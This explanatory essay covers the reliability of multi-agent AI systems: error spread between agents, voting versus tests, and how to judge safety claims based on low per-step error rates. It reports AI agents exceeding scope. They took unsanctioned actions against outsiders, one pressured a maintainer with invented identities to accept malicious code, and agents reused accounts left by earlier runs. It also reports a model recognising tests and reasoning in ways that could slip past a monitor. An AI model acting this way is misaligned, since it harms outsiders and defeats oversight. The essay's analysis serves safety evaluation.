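Agents that vote separately may share errors because they have similar training. Agents that talk to each other can also adopt each other's errors. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) planted a false statement in one agent's instructions and tracked how many others adopted it. When each agent passed its work to the next, the error spread one agent at a time. It spread faster when an agent heard it from several others. If three agents repeat a false statement to a fourth, and each has an independent 30% chance of convincing it, the fourth agent has a 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, chance of adopting the statement.

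This is a problem for Christiano's scheme, in which the agents talk before they vote. The discussion may help good agents recognise a bad proposal, but it may also persuade them to accept it. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, reports that groups of large models reached almost complete consensus and corrected very few errors, while smaller models stayed more independent. It attributes this partly to capable models writing more persuasive explanations. A simple precaution is to have the agents write down their answers before they see anyone else's.

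*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of agent team on six sets of tasks, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The teams had the same computing budget as the single agents. The paper's best-known result is that independent agents amplify errors by a factor of 17.2, while teams with a central coordinator amplify them by a factor of 4.4.

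These figures are estimates, based on the logs of each run, of the extra work caused by failures of coordination. Teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents, so the figure of 17 for independent agents is not a ratio of failure rates. The system joined the independent agents' outputs together without a vote, so the result is not evidence for or against majority voting.

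*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) cites the two figures in support of a theorem. If n agents each do one part of a task, each errs with probability p, and any undetected error ruins the result, then the task fails with probability at most np. A coordinator that detects a share d of the errors reduces this bound to n(1 − d)p. But the teams in the experiment had at most four agents, so the theorem allows at most a fourfold rise in the failure rate. The 17.2 must measure something else, and the experiment supports the theorem only in that a coordinator reduces the damage.

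The effect of a team depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Change in success compared with a single agent |
|---|---|
| financial analysis | up to 81% higher |
| fixing reported problems in real software | 2 to 15% lower |
| planning in the game Minecraft | 39 to 70% lower |

In financial analysis, one agent could read company filings while another followed the news. But making an object in Minecraft is a short sequence in which each action depends on the one before. A single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and finished. A team of agents assigned one member to the recipe and another to checking the inventory, which every agent could already see, and used up its budget on messages.

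Single agents succeeded on 52% of the software tasks, independent agents on 44%, and the other teams on 49 to 51%. Each configuration attempted only 20 of these tasks, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The researchers found that teams tended to lose their advantage once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. Most of the 2025 models they tested already exceeded that level on the software tasks.

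### Errors in the plan and between the parts

Ten agents can each do their part perfectly and still deliver a program that doesn't work if the plan omitted something. If the plan is wrong 5% of the time, at most 95% of the programs can work, no matter how many agents vote on each function.

The copies can also vote on the plan. In a smaller experiment, Meyerson and colleagues asked agents to multiply two large numbers without giving them a strategy. Some agents proposed ways to split the problem into two simpler ones, and others voted on the proposals, on how to combine the results, and on the results themselves. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers. Multiplication has one correct result and well-known ways to divide it, whereas a program can have many reasonable designs, so the voters have to judge proposals that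 differ from their own, which was Christiano's condition.

Errors also occur where parts meet, as in the earlier example of the two date formats. If every part exchanges data with every other, ten parts have 45 interfaces and 100 parts have 4,950. If each interface has an independent 0.1% chance of a mismatch, all ten parts fit together 96% of the time, but all 100 do so only 0.7% of the time. If each of the 100 parts exchanges data only with the next one, there are 99 interfaces, and everything fits 91% of the time. Dividing a task into smaller parts therefore improves reliability only if it also keeps the number of interfaces low.

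Voting separately on each part doesn't reliably prevent mismatches. If most copies write dates with the day first in both parts, voting makes the parts more likely to match. But if most put the day first in one part and the month first in the other, voting makes a frequent mismatch nearly certain.

### Votes, tests and checkpoints

A test makes better use of repeated attempts than a vote because only one attempt has to be right. Suppose the 1,000-token program consists of ten functions of 100 tokens, with an error rate of 1% per token, so that a model writes a correct function 37% of the time. The system tests each function, saves it if it passes, and tries again if it fails. Each saved function is a checkpoint, a state to which the system can return without repeating earlier work. If attempts are independent and correct functions always pass, the results depend on how many wrong functions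 the tests let through:

| Wrong functions that pass the tests | Average attempts per function | Programs that work |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.7 | 100% |
| 1% | 2.7 | 84% |
| 5% | 2.5 | 44% |
| 20% | 2.0 | 5% |

With perfect tests, every program works, and this takes fewer written tokens than having three copies vote on every token, which succeeds 74% of the time. If the tests miss 5% of wrong functions, voting on every token does better, provided the copies' errors are independent. Tests have an advantage when the copies share errors, because a test can reject an answer that every copy gives. In the Colombian study, someone able to recognise a correct answer could have raised accuracy from 84.3% to 98.4%. Many programming tasks, unlike legal questions, have automatic tests that can do this.

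A test that covers several parts gives less information when it fails than when it passes. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, 2026) describes this with the mathematics of error-correcting codes, which recover messages sent over unreliable connections. If a sound test of three functions passes, all three are right. If it fails, at least one is wrong, but the test shows which one only when the other two are already known to be right. Two unverified functions that appear only in the same tests can therefore remain unresolved however often the agents exchange results. Testing one of them separately would resolve this. The theory can help an operator decide where to add tests. It cannot help decide how far to trust them, because it assumes that agents and tests may fail to answer but never give a wrong answer, and it excludes correlated failures.

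In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026) combined division, checkpoints and tests to rebuild ten Linux utilities, including the search program grep, from their manuals with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Agents turned each manual into a checklist of required behaviours and a set of tests. They then designed the program, and a separate agent criticised the design until it found no more problems. When the manual was ambiguous or left something out, the agents asked a human to decide. New agents, without the earlier agents' text in their context, then wrote the code one checklist item at a time and repeated the work until all the tests passed.

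The researchers fed large amounts of random and deliberately varied input to the new programs and to the latest human-written versions. The AI-written programs were usually as reliable as the human-written ones, and often more so. They had fewer memory errors but were more likely to hang, for example in an infinite loop.

The method addresses several weaknesses of voting. The human decision gives all agents the same reading of an ambiguous sentence, the written design is the shared plan that Christiano asked for, and the tests don't require two correct programs to look alike. But the same model wrote the code and many of the tests, so it could have misunderstood the manual in the same way in both. Random input mainly reveals crashes and hangs, and would not expose a search program that silently skips a matching line. The programs were also compared with human-written ones, not with ones that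 a single agent wrote in one run, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the reliability came from dividing the work.

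## Judging a safety claim that rests on low error rates

Votes, tests and checkpoints can make errors very rare, and a vendor may then cite the low error rate as evidence of safety, claiming for example that its agent misbehaves in only 0.01% of steps. Before relying on that figure, a customer has to find out which steps the vendor counted, how many steps the agent will take in use, whether anyone can undo a failure, and who chooses the inputs.

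### The rate per message and the rate per run

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, asked agents to break into a simulated computer network. To test the models' full capabilities, it left internet access on and switched off the developers' misuse filters. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code.

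The 122 runs contained 212,840 messages, according to Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, a company's summary of AISI's technical report. The same events therefore give very different rates:

| Unit of counting | Total | With unsanctioned actions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| message | 212,840 | 19 | 0.009% |
| run, all models | 122 | 10 | 8% |
| run, Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
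| run, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| run, the other five models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The first row counts each action as one message, although some actions must have taken many messages. By that count, the agents met the vendor's 0.01% standard, but one run in 12 included an action against outsiders.

An average run had about 1,745 messages and 0.16 unsanctioned actions. If the 19 actions had occurred independently, about 14% of runs would have had at least one. The actual share was 8% because several runs had more than one.

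Clustering also makes the estimate less certain. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to one sustained line of activity by a single agent, and agents in later runs found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. GPT-5.6 Sol took over an account from Mythos 5 this way, so its 3% rate might have been lower if AISI had tested it alone. If the runs had been independent, 10 affected runs out of 122 would be compatible with a true rate of roughly 4 to 15%. Because they were not, the range is wider, but the totals don't show how much wider.

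Other published figures are hard to compare because companies count different things. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined results from several developers. One OpenAI result covered repeated attempts at a single task. Anthropic counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each, and Google counted a challenge as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. A reported 0% can't be assessed without the number of trials, and it may be rounded. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) notes that incident reports also omit how many out-of-scope attempts came before the one that succeeded, and how many the safeguards blocked.

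### How long a failure-free test must be

Since the share of runs that fail can't exceed the sum of the error rates at all steps, the chance of at least one failure in n steps is at most nε, where ε is the average failure rate per step. At the vendor's rate of 0.01%, the limits are:

| Steps in use | Upper limit (nε) | Chance of a failure if failures are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1% |
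| 1,000 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 63% |
| 100,000 | 100% | 99.995% |

The vendor's claim guarantees nothing once n reaches 10,000 steps, and n has to include the steps of every copy of the agent. A thousand copies that each take 1,000 steps a day would misbehave about 100 times a day. Many runs can produce incidents even when the rate per run is low. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found three incidents across six runs, or about one run in 23,500.

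A customer who accepts at most a 1% chance of failure over 10,000 steps needs a failure rate per step, ε, of no more than one in a million. If the customer tests the agent on N independent steps, the chance that none fail is (1 − ε)ᴺ, which is about 5% when ε is 3/N. A test without failures therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that ε is below about 3/N. The exact limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/N), and *Physical AI* (2026) gives it as 13.9% after 20 clean trials and 5.8% after 50. For the five models with no unsanctioned actions in 44 runs, the limit is 6.6%, so their record doesn't show that they are safer than GPT-5.6 Sol.

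Confirming the vendor's claim of 0.01% with 95% confidence takes 30,000 steps without a failure, and confirming the customer's limit of one in a million takes three million. A system that only just meets the customer's limit would pass the longer test only 5% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing, its real failure rate must be about one in 28 million. If one failure occurs in N steps, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/N, so the customer would need 4.7 million steps with no more than that one failure.

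The customer could instead test complete runs. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that showing a failure rate below 1% requires 299 trials without a failure. The plan for *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for agents, includes a few hundred runs per condition for the same reason. With 10,000 steps in each run, 299 runs come to about three million steps, so testing complete runs takes no more work than testing steps individually. It also rests on a weaker assumption, because only the runs have to be independent of one another, not the steps within them.

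Shorter tests can still tell us something about common failures. Kaur, who works at a security company's research lab, considers a test of 520 prompts that finds no failures. Suppose a customer initially thinks failure rates of 1% and 0.5% are equally likely. After the test, the odds are about 14 to 1 in favour of the lower rate. If the two equally likely rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, the odds move only to 1.3 to 1.

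When a dangerous act takes several stages, the number of attempts an agent can safely make depends on what it keeps after a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) analyses a four-stage task in which an evaluator has tested each stage ten times and the agent has never succeeded. With 97.5% confidence, the agent's chance of completing the whole task in deployment stays below 1% for at least 169 attempts if every failure sends it back to the beginning, but for only 10 if it keeps each stage it has passed. AISI's agents could keep some of their progress even between runs, because the accounts they had created remained available.

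### Test conditions that change the rate

A test without failures supports a claim about how a model behaves in real use only if the test conditions resemble real use. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra through simulated hacking challenges similar to AISI's. In ten scenarios that had provoked the most misbehaviour in early trials, the model attacked outsiders in 26 of 50 runs (52%). Adding one sentence to the instructions, which said that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, reduced this to 4 of 49 (8%).

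*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) compared eight models on 100 such scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, while GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 never did. When GPT-5.5 stopped short of an attack, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its written reasoning, so it could attempt attacks more often where there are fewer obstacles. Opus 5.5 mostly cited scope or harm. But the newer Anthropic models also suspected much more often that they were being tested, and the researchers could not tell whether these models had become safer or just better at recognising tests.

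Repeated runs of one scenario add less information than new scenarios. If a model makes no errors on 100 scenarios with five runs each, the 95% upper confidence limit on its error rate is 0.6% if all 500 runs are independent, but 3% if the five runs of a scenario always have the same outcome.

### Failures that must never happen

Even an accurate average error rate doesn't rule out some rare input on which the model always fails. In the 2018 discussion of *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that such inputs remain after training, and that a realistic amount of extra computing power won't remove them. They look like ordinary inputs, but the model responds to them in ways nobody intended.

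Christiano replied that a developer can keep training the model on the unusual inputs it meets until it handles them. This works as long as each failure does limited damage. He thought the problem was harder when a model fails by dismantling the mechanism meant to correct it, because the developer may not be able to train it again.

He therefore hoped for a model that never fails catastrophically. A failure is catastrophic if people could never recover from it, even if it happened in a laboratory. This is a worst-case guarantee because it must hold for every input the model may meet. Christiano thought it might be achievable because the model can keep a wide safety margin. For example, a programming agent could refuse to delete any data that has no backup. It would refuse some harmless deletions, but it would not have to judge every borderline case correctly. His hope depended on two assumptions: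 that doing a task with such a margin is not much harder than doing it without one, and that developers can tell models that keep the margin from models that would fail in some situation.

Another participant objected that this seems incompatible with using AI for very large projects, such as preventing nuclear war. Dividing a project into small decisions and voting on each one protects against independent mistakes, but not against mistakes that many decisions share. Suppose an agent moves a hospital's records to a new system and always treats two patients with the same name and date of birth as one person. Each merged record is a small error that a clerk could correct, but after a year of new entries it may be impossible to separate thousands of them, even though no single decision looked close to catastrophic. In a project like this, the safety margin has to cover the whole plan, and it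 is much less clear how to define such a margin.

Christiano also proposed a way to get evidence about the worst case from a system that is good only on average. Many copies of the existing assistant would search together for an input that makes the newly trained model behave maliciously. If the group is usually good at this and repeatedly finds nothing, that is better evidence of safety than a random sample of inputs. One participant objected that the group might do well on most models but fail on the one the developer wants to release. Christiano answered that about half of the group's work would be checking the current model, so it could not fail there and still have a good average. He conceded that the plan fails if the group isn't capable of the search.

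Kaur's calculations support searching for harmful behaviour. Suppose a search has a 90% chance of producing harmful behaviour if a model is dangerous and a 10% chance if it is acceptable. One search that finds nothing then shifts the odds ninefold towards the model being acceptable. With a fixed set of prompts, on which a dangerous model fails 0.1% of the time and an acceptable one 0.05%, a tester would need about 4,400 clean results to get the same shift. The 90% and 10% are invented, and a tester would have to measure them for a real search.

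### When an attacker chooses the inputs

An attacker makes the same kind of search for the opposite purpose. Suppose an agent writes a program of 100,000 lines with a security hole in one of them, so 99.999% of the lines are safe. If one in ten million ordinary requests triggers the hole, a shop with 1,000 requests a day will wait 27 years on average for the first accident. An attacker who finds the faulty line can trigger the hole the same day, and then do it again. The low rate among ordinary requests gives no protection here, because the attacker will send only the request that works.

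The bound nε still holds under attack if ε is the failure rate on the attacker's inputs, but nobody can measure that rate by sampling ordinary inputs. Making systems more capable may not solve the problem. The 2023 essay *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* points out that attackers could defeat even systems far better than people at a narrow task. It suggests that performance on the worst inputs may continue to lag behind average performance.

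Christiano proposed measuring a system's security by how hard it is to find an input that makes it behave badly, instead of by the share of such inputs. If finding one is hard enough, nobody will encounter it in practice. He called making the search harder "security amplification". Each round should multiply the difficulty. If a search initially takes one day and each round doubles the time, it takes more than a million days after 20 rounds. Voting among copies doesn't achieve this, because an attacker can look for an input that misleads all of them.

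He proposed dividing the input so that no copy of the assistant sees all of it. In his example, an assistant fails whenever it reads the phrase "not playing solitaire". One copy would read only "not", another only "playing", and others would work out how the words relate without seeing the phrase. The attacker would then have to get a copy to produce the phrase itself. The copies could make that harder by varying their wording at random.

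Christiano later added a note that this method can't work on its own, although he still found the general approach plausible. Even if it worked, it would remove only the weaknesses an assistant inherits from the people it learned from, not those that arise in training. If strangers can reach a program through the internet, a customer should therefore ask for its error rate and also ask how hard skilled people have tried to break it, with how much time and what access.

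### When people can live with a steady error rate

Many systems that make errors all the time are still worth using because somebody notices and corrects the errors. Suppose an agent takes a million steps a year and misbehaves in 0.01% of them, or 100 times. A monitor catches 99 of these errors, each of which costs 50 euros to reverse, and the one it misses costs 10,000 euros. The total is about 15,000 euros a year. A company that earns 500,000 euros from the agent's work has no reason to demand a lower rate.

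The AISI incident gives this argument some support. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the first alert and found no resulting harm in the outside world. But the unsanctioned actions had begun on 25 July, and the alert came on 28 July from general security monitoring not designed to watch the agents. AISI also says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on individual people's vigilance.

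The calculation changes if a missed error can do permanent damage. If the agent makes 100 errors a year, the monitor can miss at most one error in 10,000 to keep the chance of such damage below 1% a year. To show this with 95% confidence, the monitor would have to catch every one of about 30,000 planted errors.

Planted errors may also be easier to catch than the agent's own. In an example from Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, one hidden condition determines whether an agent succeeds at each of two stages of a dangerous task, so it completes both as often as it would complete either one alone. An agent and its monitor can share such a hidden condition. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing its targets were simulated. They report that in a similar incident at Anthropic, the company's monitor would probably not have raised an alarm, because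 the model's mistaken reasoning made its actions look justified.

A more practical solution is to reduce the number of steps that can do lasting damage. Suppose only ten of an agent's 10,000 steps can do such damage, for instance by sending payments or deleting data. A 1% limit on the whole task then allows each of the ten a failure rate of 0.1%. Supporting that rate takes about 3,000 failure-free trials of such steps, instead of three million. This works only if a technical barrier makes the other 9,990 steps harmless. AISI's agents had open internet access to download tools, so almost any step could affect outsiders. Instructions are not enough, since GPT-6 Astra still attacked outsiders in 4 of 49 runs after the researchers had made the limits explicit.
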